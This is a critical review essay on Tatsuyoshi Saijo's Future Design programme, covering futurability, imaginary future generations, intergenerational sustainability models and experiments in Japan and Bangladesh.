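# Tatsuyoshi Saijo's Future Design: futurability and imaginary future generations

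## Where Future Design came from and why it faults markets and democracy

Future Design is a research programme and a method of group deliberation that the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and younger researchers began in Japan in 2012. It starts from the claim that markets, democracy and science all neglect people not yet born. It responds by designing social arrangements that bring out what Saijo calls futurability, roughly a capacity to feel happier for having put later generations first. The best-known arrangement is the imaginary future generation, in which some or all of the people in a discussion take the role of people living decades from now and argue for what they would want. Researchers have tried this in laboratories and villages in several countries, and Japanese towns have used it in planning since 2015.

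Saijo came to Future Design from mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules under which people with given preferences reach a chosen social goal. For example, when one child cuts a cake and the other picks the first slice, neither has to become less greedy, because the child who cuts gets the most by cutting evenly. Saijo received his doctorate from the University of Minnesota in 1985, taught at Santa Barbara and Tsukuba, and worked at Osaka University's Institute of Social and Economic Research from 1995 to 2013. For most of that career he built models of people who maximise their own gain, but in his experiments he repeatedly found people who did not.

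### The dinner in Amherst

On 2 March 2012 Saijo gave a seminar on the prisoner's dilemma at the University of Massachusetts, at the invitation of a former student, John Stranlund. In the dilemma, two players would both gain from cooperating, but each does better by not cooperating. Saijo had designed a set of rules, the approval mechanism, that got experimental subjects to cooperate. Saijo (2017) recalls in *フューチャー・デザイン事始め* ("The Beginnings of Future Design") that the conversation at a Chinese restaurant afterwards turned to climate change and public debt. Those problems differ from the prisoner's dilemma because the people who will bear the consequences do not exist yet, so they cannot be players.

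Accounts differ on who first noticed that Saijo's mechanism leaves out the people of the future. In the Future Design Research Center's *Future Design Declaration*, a dinner guest raises the objection. In *Future Design*, the opening chapter of a 2020 collection, Saijo writes that he raised it himself. Either way, he proposed on the spot that some living people should represent future generations and bargain with everyone else, and he called this group a Ministry of the Future. Stranlund's wife, Laura, then told him that the Iroquois, a confederacy of Native American nations around the Great Lakes, had long made important decisions from the viewpoint of people seven generations ahead.

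Saijo spent much of that night at his hotel reading about the Iroquois. His historical evidence is thin. His English chapter cites Wikipedia for a quotation from their Great Binding Law that requires every deliberation to consider the seventh generation. His Japanese account quotes a different passage, about keeping in view "the unborn of the future Nation", which gives no number of generations. But Saijo took an idea from the story, and none of the later experiments depends on its accuracy.

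Back in Osaka, Saijo told the story to a monthly study group of young researchers, mostly engineers, who renamed themselves the Seven Generations Research Society. Economists already knew that markets work badly when the future is uncertain. One member of the group, Michinori Uwasu, argued that markets would work badly for future people even without uncertainty, because those people cannot take part. His argument became the core of the programme's economics. The group then became the Ministry of the Future Project, and finally took the name Future Design when its members decided that a new government department was too narrow an aim.

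### Institutes and books

Saijo moved to Kochi University of Technology in 2013. The Osaka group had almost no money for this work and had been trying out imaginary future people in its own classes. Kochi gave each researcher an allowance of more than a million yen, and Saijo spent his on a controlled experiment. Fellow economists told him it was pointless because no group would give up money for the groups after it. The first results, in February 2014, contradicted this prediction and attracted new members to the Osaka meetings.

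Kochi University of Technology opened its Research Institute for Future Design on 1 July 2017. Saijo and Koji Kotani have both served as its director. Kotani is an environmental and experimental economist whose Rikkyo University page, *KOTANI Koji*, describes experiments in Japan, elsewhere in Asia and in Africa. Much of the evidence on Future Design comes from the institute's researchers. Its present staff include Islam, who describes in *Research on Geographic Information Science* looking for educational methods that help living people empathise with future people, and Kostiantyn Ovsiannikov, who runs experiments on whether taking future generations' view leads people to choose socially responsible investments.

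Saijo also held a post at the Research Institute for Humanity and Nature in Kyoto, where Yoshinori Nakagawa, a long-standing collaborator, is still developing the method. Saijo now works mainly at the Future Design Research Center at Kyoto University of Advanced Science. The center runs online workshops about twice a month and helps local governments, ministries and companies try the approach.

Keiso Shobo published the first book, *フューチャー・デザイン：七世代先を見据えた社会* ("Future Design: A Society That Looks Seven Generations Ahead"), in 2015. Saijo calls it a manifesto. Almost none of the contributors had research funds, so each wrote about the research they would do with funding. The 2020 Springer volume is an expanded English edition. Its contributors argue that markets and democracy need correcting on behalf of future generations, and they examine what that would mean for water, forests, cities and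 public finance. One chapter covers how to set up a Ministry of the Future. In the preface, Saijo concedes that parts of the argument may be "unskillful or incomplete".

A later Japanese volume took up Future Design and philosophy. In *「私たち」を問い直す* ("Questioning 'Us' Anew"), Miyata (2019), who works on Heidegger and Arendt, starts from the obvious objection that nobody can talk with future people and asks whether this has to count as a defect. He reads the exercise as valuable because it changes how participants talk about time and whom they mean by "we".

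### The diagnosis

Saijo uses the term "future failure" for a decision or system that benefits people now and leaves heavy burdens on later generations. His standard examples are climate change, disrupted nitrogen and phosphorus cycles, and government debt, which in Japan was 2.36 times GDP in 2018. He blames each institution separately, and some of his arguments are stronger than others.

Economists value the theorem that competitive markets, under certain conditions, waste nothing. Saijo illustrates the conditions with a fish auction. Boats bring in a fixed catch at dawn, buyers bid, and by noon every fish has gone to someone willing to pay for it. Nobody at the auction speaks for those who will want fish in fifty years, and the theorem does not cover them because it describes a single moment. Saijo (2025) adds in *Future design*, his newest statement, that future people may want us to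 leave resources in the ground but have no money to buy them from us.

That is hard to dispute, but markets can still protect some things for the future. Someone who owns a young forest can sell it to a younger buyer, who can sell it on, so today's owner gets paid for leaving the trees standing. Such resales can protect things that have owners and keep their value, but not the atmosphere, which nobody owns, and they work against future taxpayers when the thing being sold is government debt. Saijo concedes that some investment serves later generations, but says there is "little evidence" that this is mainstream practice. He offers no figures, so his premise is better taken as a claim about particular goods than about markets in general.

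The second criticism of markets is discounting, the conversion of future costs and benefits into smaller present values. Saijo imagines a disaster 500 years from now that costs Japan 500 trillion yen, about a year's GDP. At 7% a year, the rate he gives for American public works, avoiding it is worth one yen today. At the 3.5% he gives for Britain, avoiding it is still worth only about 17 million yen.

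A smaller example in Saijo (2018), in *Future Design*, which he credits to a colleague named Saito, shows how ordinary a rate is enough to do the damage. It uses the payoffs of a laboratory game in which each generation chooses between more money now and leaving the next generation's options intact. If the first generation takes the larger sum and all the others hold back, the first gets 36 dollars and every later one gets 18. If everyone holds back, every generation gets 27. Let r be the discount rate per generation, so that a dollar one generation away counts as 1/(1 + r) dollars today. Added up over an endless line of generations, the two streams are worth:

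- first generation takes more: 36 + 18/r
- every generation holds back: 27 + 27/r

The first stream is worth 9 − 9/r more than the second, because the first generation gains 9 once, each later generation loses 9, and those losses are discounted at the rate r. The two streams are equal at r = 1, where both are worth 54. At that rate, 100% per generation, each generation counts for half as much as the one before, but spread over 30 years it is only about 2.3% a year. Above that, the selfish stream has the higher present value. It is worth about 4 dollars more at 3.5% a year, and over 7 dollars more at 7%.

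The usual defence of discounting is that money can grow, so if we take a benefit now and invest it, later people may end up with more than they lost. The game excludes this because no generation can save its extra 9 dollars for the next one. How well the example applies to real policy therefore depends on whether money can make up for the loss and whether anybody actually sets the money aside. Saijo raises a different concern in a footnote, where he doubts that it makes sense to treat one generation's payoff as the present value of everything that all generations will receive.

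Saijo also faults democracy because future people can't vote, so candidates answer to the living. He asks us to imagine a candidate for mayor who promises an immediate ban on fossil-fuel vehicles, power plants and chemical fertilisers for the sake of future generations, and who would surely lose. I don't think this example supports his point well. By his own estimate, about half the world's population depends on synthetic fertiliser, so voters could reject that candidate out of concern for their grandchildren.

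His survey of constitutions is more useful. Germany's Basic Law and the Swiss and Russian constitutions refer to responsibility toward future generations, and in 2004 France added an environmental charter that protects their capacity to meet their own needs. Saijo finds no mention of "generation" in the American constitution, though its preamble names "our Posterity". He is still right that such phrases are mostly abstract and rarely oblige living people to give anything up. He also acknowledges that the French and German provisions show that a democracy can take future people's interests into account.

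Some evidence suggests that living citizens are less selfish than the argument requires. Toshiaki Hiromitsu, a Finance Ministry official, asked teams of three ordinary Japanese people whether to share a long-term burden with later generations or postpone it for 30 years or more. According to Saijo, 60 of the 83 teams without an imaginary future person chose to share it. Older people were somewhat keener to postpone, but much less so than their life expectancy would predict. A discussion among three people is very different from an election, but the result suggests that the problem lies partly in how elections collect people's views, and not only in the views themselves.

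Saijo faults science because researchers mostly work on what they want to, and even the conscientious ones cannot foresee the results. His example is the Haber-Bosch process, in industrial use since 1913, which makes ammonia from nitrogen in the air. Ammonia is used to make both fertiliser and explosives. Saijo (2022), in *Future Design*, traces the consequences. Between 1961 and 2020, nitrogen fertiliser use grew more than tenfold and population grew about two and a half times, and fossil-fuel use and nitrogen pollution rose with population. Carl Bosch, who industrialised the process, wondered in 1932 whether it would have been better to fail, but dismissed the question, saying that "progress in science and technology cannot be stopped."

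The case supports the second half of the complaint much better than the first. Haber-Bosch addressed a public concern. Saijo's own slides begin with the British chemist William Crookes, who warned in 1898 that mass starvation would start around 1930 unless chemists found a way to make fertiliser from the air. It is also far from clear that someone representing future generations in 1913 would have voted against a process that went on to feed billions of those people.

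### Human nature and the feedback loop

Saijo sees four human traits behind the institutions. He takes three from the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky. Contrast is our tendency to react to changes and differences more than to absolute levels; sociality is our ability to cooperate, which let humans reach the top of the food chain despite being physically weak; and impulse is our attraction to whatever is tasty and in front of us. The fourth, optimism, comes from the work of the neuroscientist Tali Sharot.

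Markets, on this account, reward contrast and impulse while weakening sociality. Shoppers will cross the road for petrol that is a cent cheaper, and they wear factory-made sweaters without knowing who made them, whereas a grandmother would once have made them. Cheap fossil energy then strengthened contrast, impulse and optimism, which increased the desire for growth, in a continuing cycle. In another paper, Saijo (2020) suggests that the market and democracy in their present form both came from liberalism.

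This is the most speculative part of the diagnosis, as Saijo acknowledges, because hardly any research connects these traits to social systems. The evidence for optimism includes an experiment by the economist Colin Camerer in which fourteen people decide whether to enter a trivia contest. The top six entrants share 50 dollars and every other entrant pays 10. With eleven entrants the gains and losses cancel out, yet usually twelve or thirteen enter. People evidently overrate their own rank at trivia, but the contest doesn't show whether they are also too optimistic about the climate a century from now.

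### Would better voting rules be enough?

A mechanism designer who accepted all of this would look for new rules that suit people's existing preferences. Saijo objects that mechanism design treats those preferences as fixed, whereas Future Design aims to change them. He is no more hopeful about nudges, the small prompts favoured by behavioural economists, which he thinks might cut greenhouse gases by a few percent but hardly to near zero. But changing what people want is much more ambitious than changing how they vote, and there would be little reason to attempt it if a better voting rule were enough.

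One possible remedy is Demeny voting, named after the demographer Paul Demeny, in which parents cast votes on behalf of their children. The economist Yoichi Hizen tested it in the laboratory. Some participants had one vote, like older people with no children at home. Others had two, their own and a child's. A third type represented the future generation and had none. The voters chose between a large reward for the current generation and an even split between the current and future generations. Saijo reports that many one-vote participants backed the even split under ordinary voting, but half switched to the selfish option under Demeny voting.

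The extra votes partly cancelled themselves out. Saijo (2019) explains in *フューチャー・デザイン* that parents did not always use the second vote for the child, and that adults without children who had been voting for the young no longer reliably did so. Perhaps they felt that the future now had its own representatives and was no longer their concern, though the experiment doesn't establish the motive. Hizen concluded that voting needs help from other institutions, such as the ombudsman Hungary set up to watch the government on behalf of the future.

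Other laboratory evidence is more favorable to voting. In *Cooperating with the Future* (2014), Oliver Hauser and colleagues had successive groups draw on a shared resource that would survive for the next group only if the current one took little enough. When individuals decided for themselves, a few greedy ones usually ruined it. The resource usually lasted when the group held a binding vote, because a cooperative majority could restrain the rest.

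Yoshio Kamijo, Saijo and their colleagues, who ran the first Future Design experiment at Kochi, reply that this works only where most voters are prosocial, meaning that when they divide money with a stranger they prefer equal or jointly high payoffs to maximising their own. This limitation matters because only about a fifth of participants in later experiments in Dhaka, Bangladesh, were prosocial. The Kochi results suggest that even a prosocial majority may not be enough. There, 78% of participants were prosocial, but without an imaginary future person only 28% of groups chose to protect the next generation, and all of those groups consisted entirely of prosocial members.

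## What futurability means and whether the concept holds up

Future Design can change what people want only if they already have some futurability for a better institution to bring out. Saijo has reworded his definition of futurability several times since 2018, and the versions differ on who has it.

### Three wordings

Under Saijo's 2018 definition, a person shows futurability when they decide and act to give up a current benefit and become happier as a result, "as long as it enriches future generations". This requires both an actual sacrifice and an actual gain for later people. In *Future Design for Sustainable Nature and Societies*, Saijo (2022) instead describes futurability as a "possibility" that the present generation will put later generations' interests ahead of its own. This version omits happiness and applies to a whole generation rather than a person. It is also the closest to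 the Japanese term, 将来可能性, literally "future possibility".

In 2025 Saijo returned to defining futurability in terms of individuals and their feelings, as the "ability to feel happiness by aiming for the happiness of future generations", including when this requires a sacrifice today. The definition requires only the ability to feel happy when aiming for this goal, so a person can have futurability without achieving the goal or ever using the ability. Nakamura and Omoto, two officials who reviewed Saijo's 2024 book for the Finance Ministry's magazine, explain that many of us feel happy when we go without a little so that our children or grandchildren get something better. They describe futurability as that latent willingness extended to all of society.

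A few hard cases bring out how far the wordings differ. The table shows whether each case counts as futurability.

| Case | 2018 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone sacrifices from duty, without gladness | No | Yes | Not on this evidence |
| Someone feels glad but gives up nothing | No | No | Perhaps |
| A hungry parent gladly feeds a child | Yes | Yes | By the words, yes; Saijo means more |
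| A glad, well-meant sacrifice harms later people | No | Yes | Yes |

The most awkward case for Saijo is someone who acts out of duty without being glad to. A taxpayer might vote for higher taxes to pay down the national debt and think this fair, but resent paying them. Later generations gain as much from this taxpayer as from a cheerful one, yet only the 2022 wording clearly includes both. The 2025 article is inconsistent, since its summary describes futurability as an ability to put future happiness before immediate gains, without requiring gladness. There could be a practical reason to require it, because people who enjoy giving something up may be more likely to keep doing it, but this would need testing.

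Whether the glad person who gives up nothing has futurability depends on how one reads the clause "even at the expense of immediate gains". If it means that the person would still be glad after sacrificing immediate gains, we can't tell whether they have futurability until they face that sacrifice.

*Future Forebearers* (RSA, 2021), Saijo's short popular account, introduces futurability through his favourite example, parents in a food shortage. By 2025 he treats their behaviour as a sign of a more basic ability, "transcendability", which means looking beyond the present and planning against threats. He traces this ability to Swartkrans in South Africa, where early humans used fire more than a million years ago, probably to keep leopards away. Futurability is supposed to extend parental care to people who are not our relatives, though its definition does not mention relatives.

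Parents going hungry to feed their children is not enough evidence that people also care about unrelated future generations. Many birds and mammals do the same, and evolution favours it because the young carry their parents' genes, which is no reason to care about strangers in 2150. A fire at the mouth of a cave protected the people who lit it that same night, so lighting one need not show concern for later generations.

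Well-meant harm matters because many future failures, including the Haber-Bosch process, began with good intentions. Under the 2018 wording, good intentions seem not to count as futurability if things turn out badly. The 2025 wording makes better sense as a description of a trait, since nobody can be sure how a policy will look in a century. But it also means that a society high in futurability could keep causing future failures.

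### Happiness, left undefined

None of the versions explains what "happiness" or "enriching" means. Saijo (2024), in *Futurability, Survivability, and the Non‐Steady State in the Intergenerational Sustainability Dilemma*, defends this omission as deliberate. He argues that if futurability is an inherent human property, people will naturally recognise happiness and enrichment in each situation. He contrasts his approach with that of Geir Asheim, an economist of intergenerational equity, whose measure of well-being leaves out the welfare parents get from their children's well-being. Asheim thinks such altruism is good for a society's long-term development but takes it as given. Saijo wants to study that altruism, and calls the arrangement a division of labour.

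An experimental programme can reasonably start from a rough everyday notion of futurability, but it has to be able to find that someone lacks the trait. The standard laboratory games record which option people choose. Those choices can show that a group put later groups first, which is enough under the 2022 wording, but not that anyone was glad about it.

"Enriching" has a different problem, because future people will disagree with each other. In *社会教育プログラムおよび意思決定プログラムとしてのフューチャー・デザイン* ("Future Design as a Programme for Public Education and Decision-Making"), the environmental ethicist Kazuhiko Ota (2018) warns that treating them as one group hides these conflicts. He suggests creating several imaginary future generations, some describing different futures and others gaining or losing from the same one. He also asks whether any living person can properly speak for the unborn, and thinks Future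 Design partly answers this by treating the task as theatre. A participant in a special cap or coat is visibly playing a role, so nobody has reason to mistake the performance for the real wishes of people in 2060.

### What futurability is not

The philosopher William MacAskill defines longtermism as the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Futurability is a psychological capacity, so whether people have it is independent of whether longtermism is true. The distinction is sound, but Saijo still needs a moral premise. Our ability to take pleasure in putting later generations first doesn't show that we should do so, just as our capacity for revenge doesn't show that we should take it.

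Saijo's objection to sustainable development is about who must make sacrifices. In 1987 the Brundtland Commission, a United Nations body, defined it as meeting the needs of the present without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. Saijo complained in 2017 that the word "sustainability" avoids the real issue, which concerns the benefits of present and future generations. Japan, for example, cannot reduce the debt it leaves behind without some cost to people alive now. He also asks whether we must really meet the present "needs" of affluent people whose way of life causes future failures. This second complaint is a little unfair to the commission, which gave overriding priority to the essential needs of the world's poor. But its short definition does make it easy to believe that nobody will have to give anything up.

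A nudge changes what people do without changing how they think. If an electricity company signs its customers up for solar power unless they object, most of them will help future generations without thinking about them. These customers would not have shown futurability under the 2018 or 2025 wording, and mechanism design doesn't require futurability either.

### Presentability and pastability

In his September 2024 slides, *Future Design 2024*, Saijo (2024) presented two abilities alongside futurability, and he defined them fully the following year. One of them, presentability, is the ability to feel happiness by aiming for the happiness of others in one's own generation, even if that means giving up immediate gains. Saijo wants it to remedy "present failures" such as extreme inequality. He notes that the richest 1% own about 38% of the world's assets and the poorer half only 2%, and that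 a perfectly efficient market could also produce this distribution. He separates presentability from empathy because we can understand how someone feels and still decline to help.

Pastability is the "ability to evaluate the decisions and actions of people in the past", with gratitude, criticism or indifference. Saijo first tried a definition that matched the other two but found that it didn't work. People in 1950 gave up their own gains, and any happiness about doing so was also theirs. We are part of the later generation that benefited, so all we can do now is judge them.

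Pastability is therefore a different kind of thing from the related concepts. A historian could correctly condemn every selfish decision of the last two centuries without ever giving up any money for people born later. Saijo thinks that judging the past makes people better at caring about the future, but that is a causal claim, and the definition doesn't guarantee it.

### Do people have it?

The most direct evidence comes from Inoue, Himichi and colleagues (2021), in *People prefer joint outcome prosocial resource distribution towards future others*. They surveyed 824 Japanese adults aged 30 to 49 online. Each participant made twelve choices about dividing points with an imaginary stranger. A typical set of options was:

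- 350 points for oneself and 200 for the stranger
- 300 for oneself and 50 for the stranger
- 300 each
- 300 for oneself and 400 for the stranger

The researchers randomly assigned 206 people to each of four versions, in which the participant, the stranger, both or neither lived 40 years in the future. They classified everyone who made the same type of choice at least eight times.

When both people lived in the present, 149 participants mostly chose equal shares and 26 mostly chose the highest combined total. When the stranger lived 40 years ahead, 88 mostly chose equal shares and 87 the highest total. These two generous groups add up to 175 in each version, so people were no more selfish toward a future stranger than toward a present one. Many stopped choosing equal shares and let the future stranger have more.

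The study supports a much weaker claim than the one Saijo's 2024 article draws from it, that people will benefit future generations even when it reduces their own gain. Someone who chooses 300 and 400 over 300 each gives up nothing. Even compared with the selfish option, they give up 50 points, and the points were fictional. Inoue and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether people would have cut their own share further. Participants could also expect to be alive in 40 years, and they may have wanted to look good. In the Kochi experiment, which used real money, most groups without an imaginary future person took the larger sum.

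The researchers also conclude that people like to leave more to whoever lives in the future, but one of their results makes this doubtful. When participants imagined themselves 40 years ahead and the stranger in the present, 74 of them mostly chose the highest combined total, which gave more to the stranger. The number who chose selfishly also rose, from 24 to 42, which fits the researchers' conclusion better. The simplest explanation of the whole pattern may be that people care less about equality when the other person lives in another time.

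Caring for one's own children may grow into caring for strangers. The psychologist Tatsuya Kameda and a colleague sent a questionnaire to 2,000 residents of Bunkyo ward in Tokyo and received 772 usable replies. Saijo reports that people with children had a stronger wish to give policy advice on behalf of generations not yet born than people without, and that people with grandchildren had the strongest. Kameda and his colleague call this "expanded egoism", meaning that people come to see the distant future as their own problem. Inoue and colleagues, however, found no detectable difference between parents and non-parents. Their participants were under 50, so perhaps grandchildren make the difference, but offering advice also requires little sacrifice. Neither study measured whether anyone became happier by giving something up.

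### The arithmetic of sacrifice

Saijo's 2024 article also tries to show why generations would need futurability at all. It uses a model built on the numbers of the laboratory game. The first generation has 36 units of resources, consumes some and invests the rest. It takes 9 units of investment to leave things as they were, so:

next generation's resources = current resources + (investment − 9)

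Every generation needs at least 15 units to live on, and if its resources fall below that, humanity dies out. Four of the possible paths look like this, in units consumed:

| Path | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consume everything | 36 | 27 | 18 | extinct |
| Hold steady | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Sacrifice first | 15 | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| Overspend, then repair | 36 | 15 | 15 | 27 |

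If the first two generations consume everything, the third has 18 units. After meeting its own needs, it can invest only 3, which leaves 12 for its children. Under the equation, the point of no return is 24 units. A generation with 24 can live on 15, invest 9 and hand on 24, but one with less cannot stop the decline. The second generation has 27, so it can still reverse the decline. If it lives on the minimum, it can invest 12 and hand on 30, and the third generation can then invest 15 and restore the original 36.

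Economists' usual standards do little to help choose among these paths. One path is clearly better than another if some generation has more and none has less, but no path in the table is better than another in that sense, so even the one that ends in extinction isn't ruled out. Saijo calls a path sustainable if no other path is better in that sense and no generation would envy another's consumption. Only consuming 27 for ever qualifies. Consuming 15 for ever is also equal, but it is wasteful because resources pile up unused.

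The generations that repaired the damage get no credit under this standard, so Saijo adds survivability. A path is survivable if no other path is better and consumption eventually stays level or keeps rising, "far enough" above minimum needs. Some generations may have to sacrifice more than others to reach such a path. Paths that start with sacrifice and paths that repair the damage after overspending both qualify.

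His best argument for unequal sacrifice is that equal consumption is safe only while the investment needed to keep resources from shrinking stays the same. Suppose the first generation consumes 15 units and leaves 48, and then a nuclear war or pandemic raises that investment from 9 to 40. The second generation invests 30, consumes 18 and leaves 38. The third needs to invest 20 but manages 18, consumes 20 and leaves 36, after which conditions improve and consumption rises again. If the first generation had followed the equal path and consumed 27, the second would have had only 36 units and could have left at most 17. The third could then have invested only 2 of the 20 it needed, and humanity would have died out.

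The huge reward for sacrificing early and the power to avoid extinction both depend on the particular numbers used. The first generation gives up 12 units compared with holding steady, and every later generation gets 12 more, forever. That is a return of 100% per generation on an investment that never wears out. If holding steady required 22 units from the start, the first generation could not invest enough, since it can spare only 21, and no amount of futurability would save its descendants. A more modest conclusion carries over to other numbers. Where damage accumulates and people have minimum needs, delay increases the investment needed for repair and eventually makes repair impossible.

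The model also leaves out futurability, which it is meant to explain. It assumes that happiness is proportional to consumption, so a generation that lives on 15 is less happy than one that lives on 27. By Saijo's definition of futurability, the sacrifice should have made the generation living on 15 happier.

### Is the sacrifice fair?

On the path that sacrifices first, the poorest generation gives up some of what it has so that all the richer ones can be richer still. Saijo replies that people who show futurability gain a wider view and may not measure their happiness by consumption alone. That may be true, but people can be content with an unfair arrangement. A real generation would also include many people living on 15 units who never agreed to it.

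The repair path seems easier to defend, because Saijo presents extinction as the alternative. He writes that its second and third generations risked their lives for the survival of humanity. But his equation allows a less severe option that he doesn't discuss. With 27 units, the second generation could invest 9, live on 18 and hand on 27, and humanity would survive if every later generation did the same. The two generations that go down to 15 therefore each give up 3 units so that everyone afterwards can live on 27 instead of 18. That may well be worth it, but the reason for it is prosperity rather than survival. Whether 18 for ever would count as survivable depends on what "far enough" means, and Saijo gives no figure.

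The Japanese economist Keiichiro Kobayashi's attempt to justify Future Design would favour the gentler path. He starts from John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules without knowing which generation they belong to. They would pick the arrangement that is best for the worst-off generation. Under that rule, using Saijo's numbers, 27 for ever is better than sacrificing first, and after the first generation has overspent, 18 for ever is better than 15, 15 and then 27.

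Kobayashi mainly asks whether anyone would keep such an agreement. Once the veil lifts, a selfish generation has no reason to, because its descendants can't punish it. He proposes making imaginary future generations part of the agreement. People need only weak altruism at first, and those who play the role well win sympathy from others, which strengthens that altruism. Hiromitsu, the Finance Ministry official, relies on what Rawls called "the reasonable", a readiness to keep fair terms at some personal sacrifice when others keep them too. This is more reliable in one respect, since a reasonable person can do their share without enjoying it. But it also readmits the resentful taxpayer, whom Saijo's newest definition excludes.

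### Which future people?

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the name "non-identity problem" to an older puzzle about helping people who don't exist yet. A large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two, everyone alive may be someone who would not have existed under another policy. Most of us think a policy that leaves these people a damaged world is wrong, but if their lives are worth living, it has not made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed.

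Saijo cites Parfit and says that futurability builds on his work, but offers no solution to the non-identity problem. As a claim about psychology, futurability doesn't need one, because we can be glad to help whoever comes to exist. But the problem does affect "future failure", which is supposed to place a burden on somebody. The 2024 model keeps the population constant, so we can compare generation four on one path with generation four on another without asking whether they are the same people. The Haber-Bosch process, however, increased the population, and many of the people who now live with nitrogen pollution exist only because it fed their grandparents.

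In *世代間倫理における非同一性問題* ("The Non-Identity Problem in Intergenerational Ethics"), Kazuhiro Ikeda (2003) examines Parfit's answer to the problem, which appeals to a better future without reference to particular individuals. Ikeda objects that this works only if the present generation and all possible future ones share an idea of what is better. He instead requires only that the people who actually come to exist approve of our choice afterwards. Saijo's stated aim, a society for which future generations will be grateful, closely resembles this condition. But people may be grateful for almost any history that produced them, and their approval comes too late to help us decide.

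Kira, in *Properly Divided Future*, asks the more basic question of whether we need to produce a next generation at all. Saijo takes for granted in his model that extinction is the outcome to avoid. Kira resists the most destructive conclusions and argues for dividing up the time span to suit the problem at hand. That would help Saijo's model, because he uses "future generations" both for people born in 2050 and for people 500 years away. Many people born in 2050 will have parents who are already alive, and we can ask those parents what they hope for their children.

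Miyata, the Heidegger scholar, avoids the puzzle by arguing that the exercise benefits the people doing the imagining. He argues that we ordinarily think of the future as the time when our present concerns will or won't work out. He compares Future Design to the way some seriously ill people stop waiting to return to their old lives and, with someone who listens patiently, figure out what their lives are now about. Participants likewise question together what they had taken for granted, and Miyata insists that nobody should give them the answer in advance. On this reading, the exercise can succeed no matter who is born later, and even if those people inherit a worse world.

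## What experiments with imaginary future generations have found

Saijo wants living people to leave more for future generations. Since 2014, he and his colleagues have used a laboratory game to test whether including an imaginary future person leads players to leave more.

### The dilemma game

In the intergenerational sustainability dilemma game, three people form a group that stands for one generation. They have ten minutes to agree on option A, worth 3,600 yen, or option B, worth 2,700 yen, and to split the money among themselves. If they fail to agree in time, they earn nothing. When a group picks A, both options are worth 900 yen less to all later groups, so if the first group picks A, the second chooses between 2,700 and 1,800 yen. When a group picks B, the next group faces the same choice.

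Over five groups, the earnings in yen look like this:

| Group | All choose A | All choose B | Only the first chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,600 | 2,700 | 3,600 |
| 2 | 2,700 | 2,700 | 1,800 |
| 3 | 1,800 | 2,700 | 1,800 |
| 4 | 900 | 2,700 | 1,800 |
| 5 | 0 | 2,700 | 1,800 |
| Total | 9,000 | 13,500 | 10,800 |

A selfish choice earns a group an extra 900 yen, or 300 per member, and costs each later group 900. With only one later group, this would just transfer money between groups, but with two or more it reduces the total for all groups. The participants knew that other groups would follow but not how many.

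Each group takes its money and leaves before the next one chooses, so it can't expect a favour in return for taking the smaller sum. It also can't stop the next group from taking the larger sum.

### The first test at Kochi

Yoshio Kamijo, Saijo and their colleagues first ran the game in February and June 2014 with students at Kochi University of Technology. They analysed the choices of 180 students in twelve chains of five groups. In five chains, the three members of each group talked and then chose. In the other seven, one member of each group drew a card that made them the imaginary future person. This person was told to negotiate for the later groups rather than for themselves. They got no extra pay, and their earnings depended on the group's decision, as everyone else's did. The instructions referred to groups rather than generations, so the negotiators didn't have to imagine living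 in a future year such as 2060.

Groups without a negotiator chose the sustainable option 7 times out of 25 (28%), while groups with one chose it 21 times out of 35 (60%). Two assistants used recordings of the discussions to code which option each person favoured at the end. They coded final opinions for 33 negotiators, of whom 23 (70%) favoured the sustainable option. So did 36 of the negotiators' 67 partners (54%), compared with 21 of 75 people (28%) in groups without a negotiator. Groups with a negotiator had more disagreement to settle and talked for nearly six minutes on average, compared with three and a half minutes for the other groups.

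The negotiator made the most difference in groups that were not entirely prosocial. In the 30 groups with three prosocial members, about half chose the sustainable option whether or not they had a negotiator. In the other 30 groups, a negotiator raised the share from zero to about half. However, the students answered the questions about their social preferences after the game, so some may have given answers that fitted the choice they had just made.

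Timilsina, Nakagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Imaginary future generations*, went back to the recordings and found that groups were also more likely to choose the sustainable option when someone opened the discussion without favouring either side. These neutral icebreakers, like the negotiators, brought out a wider range of ideas. But nobody was assigned this role, so groups already inclined to think about later groups may have been more likely to have someone take it on.

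### How strong is the Kochi result?

The main statistical test treats the 60 groups as separate observations, though each group could see the earlier choices in its chain on a whiteboard. Kamijo and his colleagues found that neither a group's place in the chain nor the amount of money available explained the difference. Their check doesn't cover everything the groups in a chain had in common, such as having the first group's choice as an example.

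Saijo has published every group's choice, which makes it possible to compare whole chains instead. Out of five choices each, the chains made this many sustainable ones:

- without a negotiator: 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3
- with a negotiator: 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5

There are 792 ways to divide the twelve chains into a set of five and a set of seven, and 39 of them, about 5%, give a gap at least as large as the observed one. In the original test, the chance of such a gap was about 2%. The result still holds, but only just. The first group in each chain had no earlier choices to look at, so comparing only those groups avoids the problem. One of the five first groups without a negotiator chose the sustainable option, compared with five of the seven with one. This difference is encouraging, but there are far too few groups to settle the matter.

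A bigger problem is that the experimenters told the negotiators which side to take. Kamijo and his colleagues acknowledge that the effect may look larger than it is because professors were giving these instructions to students. The 2021 reanalysis describes the role as carrying no obligation, but the original wording was a plain instruction.

Obedience can't be the whole explanation, because 30% of the negotiators still favoured the larger sum, and their partners had no instruction to favour later groups. Some partners may have found the arguments convincing, while others may have felt awkward refusing someone who spoke for the next group, particularly as they could see later participants in the waiting room. The coders worked from what people said, so they could not tell whether someone had been persuaded or was being polite.

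A negotiator who is only following instructions can still protect later groups, just as a defence lawyer can help a client without believing in them. That would support Future Design as a way of running meetings. It would be much weaker evidence of futurability, because the questionnaire after the game had no question about how participants felt about giving up the money.

### Bangladesh

The next experiments used members of the public instead of Japanese students. In *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and a potential resolution*, Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2023) describe tests in Dhaka, the capital of Bangladesh, with participants ranging from managers to people living in slums. Choosing the sustainable option cost each person about 60 taka, roughly a ninth of an average Bangladeshi household's daily income. In some groups, one member became a "minister of future" and was asked to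 consider later groups as well as their own. This made no difference, as 13 of 42 groups (31%) chose the sustainable option without a minister and 12 of 42 (29%) did with one.

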